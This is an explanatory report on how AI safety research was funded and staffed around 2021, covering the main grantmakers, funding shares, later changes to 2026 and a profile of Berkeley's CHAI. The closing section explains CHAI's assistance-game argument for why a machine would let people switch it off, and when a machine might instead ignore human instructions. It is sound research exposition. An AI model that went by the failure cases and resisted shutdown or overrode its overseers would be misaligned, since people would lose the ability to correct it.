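# Where AI safety funding and staff were concentrated around 2021

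## What counted as AI safety research in 2021, and how large it was

AI safety research is research meant to reduce large-scale harm from advanced AI systems, including a loss of human control over them. Around 2021 the field had a few hundred people and spent some tens of millions of dollars a year. Most of the money outside companies came from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The field had barely existed in 2014. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, did almost all of the work that year and spent $1.75m between them.

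### Where the field ends

A lot of research on reliable or fair AI falls outside that definition, and the size of the field depends on how much of it you count. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish two communities. AI ethics formed around bias and discrimination, transparency, job losses and autonomous weapons. AI safety concentrates on catastrophes, such as AI-enabled biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and systems that escape human control. Campos and Schiff concede that the distinction is crude. People in both communities worry about privacy and manipulation, for instance, and want independent auditing.

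Counts of the AI safety field routinely leave out fairness research, but robustness and interpretability are harder to classify. Robustness researchers study whether a model still behaves properly on inputs unlike those in its training data, and someone who builds self-driving cars could easily write the same paper on this as someone who worries about human extinction. Much the same is true of interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a trained model.

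Estimates usually define AI safety research by its motive. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly set out to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from machine superintelligence. It excluded near-term policy, as well as work on verification, auditing or transparency that people were doing for other reasons. This was partly for convenience, because it is hard to judge which work in mainstream computer science is relevant and to get the budgets. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, uses much the same definition and excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market.

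The estimated size of the field depends heavily on which academic work is counted. McAleese estimates the yearly contribution of academic funding at $220,000 if only academics within effective altruism are counted, and up to $64m on a broad count. The higher figure is larger than any of the estimates for the whole field before 2021.

Classifying research by motive also errs in both directions. It misses useful work by people who would never call themselves safety researchers, and it can count everything a self-described safety organisation does, which at a university may include a lot of ordinary AI research. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to correct for this by estimating what share of projects counted as AI safety at organisations with only a partial interest in it. This is sensible, but the total then depends partly on guesswork.

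### Universities, charities and companies

In 2021, AI safety researchers worked for universities, charities and companies, each of which was funded differently.

An academic centre is a research group that is legally part of a university. FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, were both academic centres. Such centres were funded mostly by grants from private donors, with some public research money, and had to follow their universities' rules on hiring and fundraising, which cause delays. The Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that a university usually takes several months to process a grant before anyone can spend it.

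An independent institute, such as MIRI, is a non-profit outside any university or company. It can hire whom it likes but depends on donations. In 2021, the Centre for the Governance of AI left the University of Oxford, partly for more operational independence, and gave up whatever prestige the affiliation had brought.

The frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, were DeepMind (owned by Google), OpenAI and Anthropic. They pay for safety research out of investment or revenue and have little use for donations. Outsiders have generally estimated their safety spending from the size of their teams and a guess at the cost per researcher. For 2016, the Centre for Effective Altruism used $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. When a modestly paid researcher leaves a non-profit for OpenAI, measured spending on that person can rise about tenfold, though the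 person may be doing the same work as before. Several key researchers moved from MIRI and FHI to companies in 2016, so some of the growth in the spending figures is due to higher pay.

### Spending before 2021

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's figures, funding for the field roughly doubled in each of the two years after 2014, to $3.28m in 2015 and $6.56m in 2016. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. Many of the new projects were small academic ones, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Elon Musk had given $10m in 2015.

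Staff were concentrated in a few of the listed organisations. At the end of 2016 MIRI had the largest research group, with 7 research fellows and a budget of $1.75m, a little over a quarter of all spending. DeepMind probably came second among technical groups, with 3 to 4 full-time equivalents (FTE, where two half-time staff count as one), most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's in-house deep learning group, had about one each. FHI, together with a strategy centre it helped to run, was the only large group working on AI strategy, the study of how advanced AI might arrive and how societies should handle it. The company figures are based on anecdotes about hiring that the firms had not confirmed, but even if the true figures were twice as high, the three companies together had only about 12 FTE working on safety.

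McAleese quotes the Centre for Effective Altruism's total for 2017 as about $9m, but the Centre's own page gives $10.5m. The difference matters little because the figure was a forecast, made in February 2017, which the Centre described as a very loose guess. Nobody had asked the new research centres how fast they could hire, and the forecast left out the next round of Future of Life Institute grants.

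The next estimate, about $40m for 2019, comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice within the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours averaged the 2017 to 2019 grants in the database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It then guessed that other donors gave $30m a year to long-term causes and to building the movement, divided that sum among causes by impression, and added AI's share. On this estimate, AI received a tenth of the $416m that effective altruists gave in 2019, about level with biosecurity and far behind global health at $185m. 80,000 Hours asked readers to treat all of this as "extremely rough".

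The $10.5m and $40m figures measure different things, so they don't show that the field quadrupled in two years. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted what organisations spent, including companies, whereas 80,000 Hours counted what one movement's donors gave and excluded companies. The field did grow, since MIRI alone went from a budget of $1.75m in 2016 to spending around $7.5m in 2020, but the exact pace of growth is unknown.

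According to McAleese, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10m and $50m in his book *The Precipice* (2020). That range is wide, but it probably reflects what anyone knew more fairly than a single number would have.

Counts of people are no more reliable. 80,000 Hours extrapolated from a 2019 survey to estimate that about 430 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) repeats its author's earlier estimate for 2022, about 300 FTE in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and governance. The totals are similar but cover different people, because the survey figure excludes everyone outside the effective altruism movement and includes anyone who named AI as an area they worked in. The newer analysis also can't give a reliable figure for 2021, because its model assigns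 every organisation its 2025 headcount in each year since its founding. DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. When a commenter objected that the figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high, the author agreed.

### Promises and spending

Grant announcements are a poor guide to how much is spent in a given year. In 2021 Open Philanthropy promised CHAI about $11m over five years, an average of $2.2m a year, but a database of grants lists the full amount under 2021. CHAI reported spending $1.25m that year, well below plan because of the pandemic. Comparing the $11m with another institute's annual budget would therefore make CHAI look several times larger than it was.

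Early estimates adjusted for this in different ways. 80,000 Hours took a three-year average because Open Philanthropy's grants are large and irregular and often last three years or more. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money in the year the work happened. For the Future of Life Institute's grants, awarded in 2015, it assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. That schedule fits the grants as a whole but will be wrong for many individual ones.

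Regranting causes a separate error. Open Philanthropy gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that passed it on as grants to individuals and new projects. Adding up both donors' grants counts that money twice, so McAleese subtracted it.

Promised money affects how long an organisation can keep going. This is usually measured as runway, which is cash and pledged funds divided by the next year's planned spending. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small non-profit, ended 2021 with about $600,000 and planned to spend $350,000 in 2022, giving it a runway of 1.7 years. Runway is less informative for a university centre whose grants all have fixed end dates. It also doesn't measure whether an organisation could make good use of more money.

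### The main source for 2021

The fullest account of 2021 is the annual review by the pseudonymous author Larks, who had written one every year since 2016. Larks wrote it for donors and, much like a stock analyst, compared the research each organisation produced from December 2020 to November 2021 with its budget. The review also collects most of the surviving figures on individual non-profits' spending and reserves for that year.

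Larks worked mainly from public documents, emailed the organisations a few questions, and showed many of them a draft of their own entry. The budgets are therefore what each organisation chose to report, often in round numbers. MIRI said only that its 2021 spending was similar to the year before. FHI supplied no financial information, apparently because Oxford had banned it from fundraising at the time. The review has no safety budgets for the companies, so it is weakest where, in Larks's opinion, a growing share of the best work was being done.

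Judging organisations by their papers favours academics, who publish a lot, and gives a donor almost no information about MIRI, which kept most of its research private. Larks's scope is also a little wider than the definition of the field. It includes, for example, a DeepMind paper on filtering toxic language out of a model's answers, tagged as a near-term concern.

Larks also wrote that they had built up a large number of conflicts of interest that year, that a separate ethical constraint prevented them from disclosing each one, and that readers should assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. That is a serious defect in a guide for donors. It affects the verdicts on quality more than the spending figures, because a friendship or a job offer could easily bias an opinion of a paper but is much less likely to change a figure that the organisation itself supplied. The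 figures are usable with the caution due to anything self-reported, and the verdicts are one informed person's opinion.

### The field since then

The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the newest headcount, about 1,100 FTE in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical work. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory last updated on November 1, 2026, gave about $566m in 2025, including $409m from Coefficient Giving. That total is a simple sum of the directory's rows, so it counts some regranted money twice, and it leaves out what companies spend on their own teams. Coefficient Giving expects to allocate $1bn in 2026 across all catastrophic risks, including AI.

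## The donors behind research outside the companies

Three grantmakers made most of the regular grants for AI safety research outside the companies in 2021: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Together they gave an estimated $85.6m for work on AI that year, counting only part of any grant that was partly about AI. More than half of the total went to one think tank, whose research many people would not call AI safety, so it is a poor measure of the field's size.

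### Open Philanthropy

In 2021 Open Philanthropy was advising Moskovitz and Tuna on how to give away more than $15bn. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, supplies most of the money, which comes from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook and at Asana, a software company he also co-founded. Open Philanthropy's staff generally found grants through their own research rather than applications, and an investigator took charge of each one. According to Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser investigated its largest AI grant of 2021. He and the recipient's staff reviewed the public write-up before publication, so these write-ups explain a grant's purpose but are not independent assessments of the recipient.

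Open Philanthropy made 135 grants in 2021, worth $324m across all its causes. About $68.5m, or 21%, went to AI, in 28 grants. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University received $47m and CHAI received $12m, together 86% of the AI total. Most of CHAI's money came from the five-year grant mentioned earlier. The remaining $9.5m or so went to everything else, including fellowships for doctoral students.

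In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at $257,000 and its average at $1.67m. A few very large grants pull the average up, and one decision about such a grant can change the annual total by tens of millions of dollars.

Open Philanthropy's size also made its judgement hard to check. Almost everyone who knew enough to evaluate its AI grants had taken its money or might want to later, so they had a reason not to criticize it. Its grant evaluators had a good reputation, but this made it hard to tell whether they deserved it.

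### CSET and the boundary of AI safety

CSET is a think tank that studies how new technologies affect national and international security. Open Philanthropy funded its launch in January 2019 with a grant of $55m over five years. According to Good Ventures, CSET planned to give nonpartisan technical analysis and advice to the US government and the media, starting with AI. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

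The $47m in 2021 came in two grants. Good Ventures records one of $8m in January and, in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, another of $38.92m in August, meant to last three years. With the founding grant, the total is $101.9m, which agrees with CSET's own figure of over $100m. CSET expected the new money to last through 2025. However, it gives the second 2021 grant as $42m, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The grant records are probably the better source for the amount.

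A lot of CSET's work has little to do with losing control of AI systems. The Hewlett Foundation's record of a $275,000 grant to CSET in 2024, *Georgetown University*, lists its subjects as the future of work, the use of AI in the military, cybersecurity and biotechnology, and competition and cooperation between countries. CSET also compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors. That data could be useful both to someone worried about catastrophe, because governments can hardly regulate advanced AI without knowing who has the chips, and to an official concerned only with keeping the United States ahead of China.

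Most estimates of the field classify research by motive, but CSET and its donor had different motives. Open Philanthropy made the grants under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, while the think tank's stated purpose was security policy. It therefore makes sense to include CSET in estimates of what donors spent in the hope of reducing AI risk, but not in estimates of their spending on AI safety research. The second estimate is closer to the subject here, though leaving out all of CSET's work is too strict because some of it would qualify.

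### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF began in 2019 with about $2m from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and took over its grantmaking. The Berkeley charity helps university research groups with things like hiring engineers. SFF's largest funder has always been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had also funded the charity.

SFF chose grants differently from Open Philanthropy. Groups applied in rounds, several part-time evaluators considered the applications, and a formal procedure combined their views into a list of recommended grants. This probably made SFF less prone to one person's mistakes, but its money was just as dependent on Tallinn.

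In its two rounds of 2021 SFF gave away about $19.4m, of which about $13.8m was for AI. The largest grants were:

- $2.1m to the LTFF
- $1.9m to the organisation that became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy think tank
- $1.9m to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, a web forum where many people discuss AI safety
- $1.2m each to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster
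- $1m to David Krueger's research group at Cambridge

SFF spread its money much more evenly than Open Philanthropy did. Its largest recipient got about 11% of the total, while 69% of Open Philanthropy's AI money went to CSET. Many of SFF's grants supported advice, discussion and training, and relatively few paid directly for technical research.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It lets ordinary donors leave the choice of small grants to people who know the field. In late 2021 four managers ran it with several part-time helpers, and anyone could apply at any time. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. A grant of that size could pay for a few months of independent research or retraining, and the LTFF did a lot to make independent safety research a viable career.

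The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave about $4.96m in 2021, including about $3.3m (66%) for AI. Its largest grant was $572,000 for forecasting research by Philip Tetlock and others. Some AI safety organisations named another organisation they would most like donors to support, and the LTFF was by far the most common choice. Some may have hoped for grants from it, but each could expect only a small part of any extra donation, so their choice is still reasonable evidence that people in the field respected the fund.

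The LTFF was much worse at telling donors what it had done. In December 2021, the payout figure on its website was about eight months out of date and left out 55 grants worth $3.5m, about 70% of what it gave that year. It had also started letting applicants request anonymity. Members of the public who donated to benefit from its managers' judgement had little recent evidence for assessing it.

### Shares of the total

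With CSET, Open Philanthropy gave about 80% of the three grantmakers' money for AI in 2021. Without CSET, its share was about 56%.

| Grantmaker | Grants for AI, 2021 | Share | Grants without CSET | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $68.5m | 80% | $21.5m | 56% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.8m | 16% | $13.8m | 36% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3.3m | 4% | $3.3m | 8% |
| Total | $85.6m | 100% | $38.6m | 100% |

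Regranting makes these totals slightly too high and Open Philanthropy's share slightly too low. SFF gave $2.1m to the LTFF, and if about two-thirds of that went to AI, like the rest of the LTFF's money, the table counts about $1.4m twice. Removing that amount from the total that excludes CSET leaves $37.2m and raises Open Philanthropy's share to 58%. Open Philanthropy also gave to the LTFF, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its gifts at about 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. Leaving the LTFF out of the sum altogether would raise Open Philanthropy's share to 61%.

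Multi-year grants are a bigger problem. If only a fifth of CHAI's five-year grant is counted in 2021, Open Philanthropy's total without CSET falls to $12.7m and its share to 43%, a little below SFF's. But this correction is one-sided, because it removes the later years of a 2021 grant without adding the 2021 instalments of earlier grants. The 56% is a share of money promised in 2021, and the share of money spent that year is unknown.

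The table also leaves out individual donors, who were unusually generous in 2021. According to McAleese, MIRI received $15.6m from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4m from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Adding both gifts to the total without CSET lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 37%. But research groups could not plan on such gifts, and those with salaries to pay every year depended mostly on the regular grantmakers.

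### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

Buterin made a far larger gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the same year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* includes a $25m cryptocurrency donation to FLI in its chart of the field's funding but leaves out an "enormous" one of $665m.

ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which reproduces figures from FLI's tax filings, shows contributions of $670.5m in 2021, up from $482,000 in 2020. FLI calls Buterin its largest donor by far. His gift was therefore worth about $665m on paper when FLI received it, and the $25m can be at most a small part of it.

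The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had much less to spend than the $665m it was given. It lost $123.6m on sales of assets in 2021, and its *Statements of Financial Position* show a further $150.8m of investment losses in 2022. Together these losses come to about two-fifths of the gift, which leaves roughly $390m.

Most of that money left FLI in 2022, when it made $372.7m in grants to charitable organisations and its net assets fell from $537m to $11.6m. A good part of it seems to have moved to other organisations for later use rather than being spent on research immediately. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, lists $25m in contributions in 2022 to the Future of Life Foundation, whose president, Anthony Aguirre, also runs FLI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, which covered most of FLI's spending in 2025. FLI's net assets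 were only $5.1m at the end of 2024, far too little to cover that spending, so another organisation must hold the endowment.

The 2024 tax filing shows $21.1m in contributions, but most of that was probably Buterin's money coming back. The Future of Life Institute reported only $85,000 from individual and new donors that year and said its endowment covered the rest of its costs.

FLI's own spending has been much smaller than the gift. It spent $16.1m in 2021, and Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, another database of tax filings, lists $13.4m of grants to three organisations:

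- $10m to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for charitable work in support of FLI's mission
- $3.25m to the Improve the News Foundation, for tools that help people find out what is true
- $120,000 to The Future Society, for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act

None of this was clearly AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then spent $16.3m in 2023, $17.4m in 2024 and $46.2m in 2025. The 2025 figure includes $26.7m in grants and $5.8m for media and outreach. Some of the money has gone to academic centres. For example, FLI paid for a five-year director's post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023.

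Counting Buterin's $665m gift to FLI as 2021 funding would therefore badly overstate the field's total, since the gift was about 17 times as large as everything the three regular grantmakers gave, excluding CSET. The $16.1m that FLI spent that year is a much better figure to use. The gift mattered more later, because it gave FLI a source of money that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn did not control. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions, though Tallinn helps make them as one of its five directors.

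### The FTX Future Fund

At the end of 2021 the field seemed about to gain another very large donor. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, were setting up a foundation. They hired Nick Beckstead, who had made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, to run it. The foundation's Future Fund opened in February 2022.

The fund moved quickly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave about $32m to AI safety between February and August 2022. That is half as much again as Open Philanthropy promised in the whole of 2021 without CSET. The grants included $5m to Ought, a non-profit that was building a research assistant called Elicit, $1.5m for theoretical work on alignment by Lionel Levine at Cornell, and $490,000 for a programme to train students in machine learning safety. (FTX also held a stake in Anthropic, which was an investment and separate from the fund.)

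FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund shut down. Many recipients of donations made after August 11 had to return money they may already have spent, because bankruptcy proceedings can reclaim payments made shortly before a collapse. McAleese leaves out grants made after August 1 for this reason, and warns that even the $32m may be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants it had promised.

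The loss of future grants was larger than either. People had expected FTX to give several hundred million dollars a year to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. Organisations had made plans on that basis, and new people had been encouraged to enter the field.

After years of finding too few good projects to fund, AI safety grantmakers were short of money by the middle of 2023. That September, the LTFF reported a funding gap of $450,000 a month. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund that relied mainly on Tallinn, received about 600 applications for its first round and had about $5m to give. It is hard to say how much of the shortage was due to FTX, because the success of ChatGPT had brought many more people into the field at about the same time and would have increased competition for grants anyway.

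The established donors made up some of the difference. In 2023 SFF gave about $30m for AI safety, more than double its 2021 figure, and Open Philanthropy gave about $46m. But Open Philanthropy was short of people to assess grants. In September 2023 only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical AI safety. A field that relies on one large grantmaker can run short of funding even when that grantmaker has plenty of money, because its staff can't assess applications fast enough.

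The field kept going after FTX collapsed because it had other donors, which is the usual argument for diversification. But FTX was the new donor that was supposed to reduce the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy, and it proved the least reliable. After it failed, the field's funding was almost exactly as concentrated as before. Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF together gave about $80m for AI safety in 2023. Open Philanthropy's share was 57%, compared with 56% in 2021 excluding CSET.

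Buterin, FTX and MIRI's anonymous donor all gave money that came from cryptocurrency. Because their wealth could fall in the same month, they offered much less protection against a loss of funding than three unrelated donors would have.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Groups that relied on Open Philanthropy faced the risk that it might change its mind about what to fund. By about 2024 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, and the groups affected had few other funders to turn to. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Open Philanthropy published shortly before changing its name, gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may be a poor fit for Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy also judged that some work fell below its standard, including most research on agent foundations (the mathematical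 study of idealised decision-makers), which MIRI had long pursued.

Other gaps in Good Ventures' funding had different causes. Many think tanks outside the United States avoided its money because they didn't want to appear to be under American influence. Foundations can't legally contribute to political campaigns. Some technical non-profits that Good Ventures was happy to support probably received too little because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess them.

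Groups in these categories had access to perhaps a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. In an SFF round around that time, they probably had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other groups to get a grant. Both figures are informal guesses, but it makes sense that these groups had a harder time getting funded, because when a donor with more than half of the money stops funding an area, the remaining donors can't replace that money without dropping something else.

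A dominant donor can also be slow to respond. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making grants for this research in the meantime. That fund started in 2023 and had raised about $30m in three years, so it could cover only a small part of what Coefficient Giving was missing.

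### New sources and the largest donor's share in 2026

Several new sources of money have appeared since 2021, and governments have announced the largest sums. Little of the government money is available to the kind of group that Open Philanthropy funds. In April 2023 the British government promised £100m for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, but the taskforce was a public body with its own work on risk and regulation. A £117m British programme for doctoral training in AI covered subjects including health, farming and defence, and only part of it concerned trustworthy AI.

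The US National Science Foundation's programme is closer to AI safety research. It offered $20m over 2023 and 2024 for subjects such as robustness and interpretability, and universities and non-profits could both apply. But $5m of that came from Open Philanthropy, so this is another case of regranting, this time through a government agency.

Private donors have grown faster:

- Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises rich donors, directed over $60m to AI risk in 2025. It then moved about $177m in the first half of 2026.
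- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100m in 2026, some of it outside AI safety.
- SFF plans to give between $20m and $40m.
- Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses SFF's method of choosing grants, plans to give about $20m in its first round. Its first backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, so most of this is money from familiar donors.

The LTFF, by contrast, has become less important. In April 2026 it was looking for new leaders and had not published an account of its grants since early 2024.

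The OpenAI Foundation could change the field's funding most. The non-profit owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to give away $1bn in 2026 across all its causes, which include the life sciences and the economic effects of AI. Its "AI resilience" team, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Only part of this is AI safety research. The foundation would diversify the field's funding, but its wealth depends on the success of OpenAI, whose systems many of its grantees would be studying.

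In 2025 Coefficient Giving was still the largest grantmaker, giving $409m of the $566m, or 72%, that known funders gave for AI safety. Its estimates allow a rough check on that total. It estimates that philanthropists gave $9bn to $15bn to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies that the latter received between $450m and $750m. Even if the true total for 2025 was $750m, Coefficient Giving's share would be 55%.

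Whether Coefficient Giving provides at least half of the money in 2026 depends on plans that may change. It expects to more than double its AI grants, to over $818m. If Longview keeps up its pace for the whole year, it will move about $354m, and Macroscopic and SFF could add up to $140m. Coefficient Giving's share would then fall below half only if the OpenAI Foundation gave more than about $320m to AI safety. The foundation could do this with its $1bn budget, but it would use about a third of the money, and it has announced only about $130m in grants so far.

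Coefficient Giving's share also no longer comes from just one couple. It now advises more than 20 other donors who give to AI safety, and it is looking for more. But Moskovitz and Tuna still supply most of its money, so if they changed their minds, it would affect AI safety research in 2026 at least as much as it would have in 2021.

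## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was the second-largest recipient of Open Philanthropy's AI money in 2021, after CSET. Its researchers study how to build AI systems that people can keep under control even if the systems become better than people at making decisions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded it in August 2016. He was already well known as co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on AI.

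### The founding grants

Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. According to its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar standing. Open Philanthropy also meant the grant to build the field of AI safety. It reasoned that researchers would find the field easier to enter if they had somewhere to learn about it, and that a well-funded centre at a major university might persuade other computer scientists that the subject belonged in machine learning.

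Russell already had about $2.1m for his own research and his students. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had given $1.5m of this over ten years, and the rest came from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Most of the money was already allocated, and Russell didn't want to announce a centre without a lot more. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7m to $10m over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the NSF's decision, because it was many months away and competition for the grants was strong.

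CHAI then grew more slowly than Russell or Open Philanthropy had hoped. Russell thought it could spend $1.5m to $2m in its first year and eventually about $7m a year. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would spend at least $2m a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. But CHAI spent only $1.65m in 2020, so the forecast was probably too optimistic about spending.

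### Who pays for what

A donor to a university centre pays for only some of the people who work there. An American research university normally pays its professors for the academic year, and the professors use grants to pay their doctoral students, their postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) and sometimes themselves over the summer. For example, in November 2019 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI another $200,000 over two years. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, CHAI planned to spend it on research by graduate students and postdocs.

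Universities also charge for overheads, such as buildings and administration. On American government grants, these can add more than half to the direct cost of the research. Foundations usually pay a lower rate, and universities often take only a small fee from gifts. According to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022), CHAI's main support came as gifts, so a larger share of it probably reached researchers than if it had come from the government.

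A centre needs several years' funding secured before it can safely take on doctoral students. If it has 25 students, five in each year of a five-year degree, then at the start of an academic year the new students need five more years of support, the group above them four, and so on. That adds up to 75 student-years, three times the 25 it funds each year. The centre therefore needs three years' funding to support its current students until they finish, and four if it also wants to admit five more the next autumn. In practice, students can teach or win fellowships if a grant runs out, so a centre can take some risk. But a professor who can promise only one year of funding will struggle to recruit good students, which is partly why Open Philanthropy gave Russell five years of support.

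### Spending and reserves

CHAI's spending fell from $1.65m in 2020 to $1.25m in 2021, when the pandemic kept it well below plan. CHAI planned to spend $1.75m in 2022. At the end of 2021 it had around $11m in cash and pledges, enough to last a little over six years at the planned 2022 rate, or five years if spending rose to $2.2m a year.

Most of this came from Open Philanthropy's five-year renewal grant of January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the grant at $11,955,246, but that figure dates from an April 2024 update, and the original grant was probably about $600,000 smaller. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total support for CHAI by June 2022 at just over $17.1m, which leaves about $11.4m for the renewal after subtracting the 2016 and 2019 grants.

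The renewal grant had four years left at the end of 2021. At $1.75m a year, CHAI would have spent only $7m of its $11m in that time. Spending all of it by early 2026 would have required about $2.75m a year, more than twice what CHAI spent in 2021. Lack of money therefore probably didn't limit CHAI's growth that year, and another large donation would mostly have let it operate for longer.

CHAI still depended heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum, SFF had given CHAI a little under $780,000 by June 2022, and Effective Altruism Funds, the group of funds that includes the LTFF, had given a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy had given about 95% of the money from these three sources, or about 85% if the total includes all of the $2.1m that Russell had before the launch.

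### Staff and output

In April 2022 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, 5 staff, and about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. Thomas and Eli (2022), who surveyed groups working on technical AI safety, estimated its size at about 20 FTE but marked the figure with a question mark. They said they knew little about most academic work in the field, so the estimate is only a rough guess at how much time all these people gave to CHAI.

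CHAI's own budget can't have paid for everyone. Even the $1.75m planned for 2022 comes to just $50,000 for each of the 35 non-faculty researchers and staff, which would hardly cover a doctoral student's pay and tuition at Berkeley, let alone a postdoc's salary. Some students had outside fellowships, such as one from the Hertz Foundation, and others probably worked on their supervisors' other grants.

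The number of papers supports the same conclusion. CHAI researchers published 54 papers between the middle of 2020 and the end of 2021, and the centre spent about $2.1m in that time. That is less than $40,000 a paper, which is implausibly little for research that often takes several people most of a year. Other employers paid many of the authors. Russell lists, for instance, a paper by two researchers at Cornell and another by three at Arizona State University.

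This makes CHAI look very productive for its budget, but its donors can't take credit for all of the papers, because some affiliates would have written the same ones without CHAI. The budget therefore understates how much research people connected with CHAI produced.

### What the research was about

Much of CHAI's theoretical work concerns assistance games, which Russell and his colleagues first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a human and a machine get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the machine starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises these probabilities as it observes what the human does.

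In such a game the machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the action and waits, a human who knows U will allow it only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, which is never less than E[U] or 0. For example, if the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6.

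The argument fails if the machine is already certain about U, because it then gains nothing by waiting. It also weakens if the human makes mistakes, since the machine may sometimes do better by ignoring a bad instruction. CHAI researchers later studied humans who give unreliable feedback or don't fully know their own preferences. Given these conditions, Founders Pledge's charity evaluation *Center for Human-Compatible AI* overstates the result when it credits CHAI with a proof that assistance games lead to machines that necessarily defer to humans. The first paper on the idea came out in June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant can only have paid for the later work.

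Other CHAI researchers studied the neural networks that companies were building. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph of linked neurons and looked for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. Trained networks divided into such groups more cleanly than randomly generated ones. If each group did a recognisable job, researchers could study a large network one part at a time. Clustering alone doesn't prove that the groups do such jobs, so Shlomi Hod and colleagues followed up with ways to test whether a group performs a subtask.

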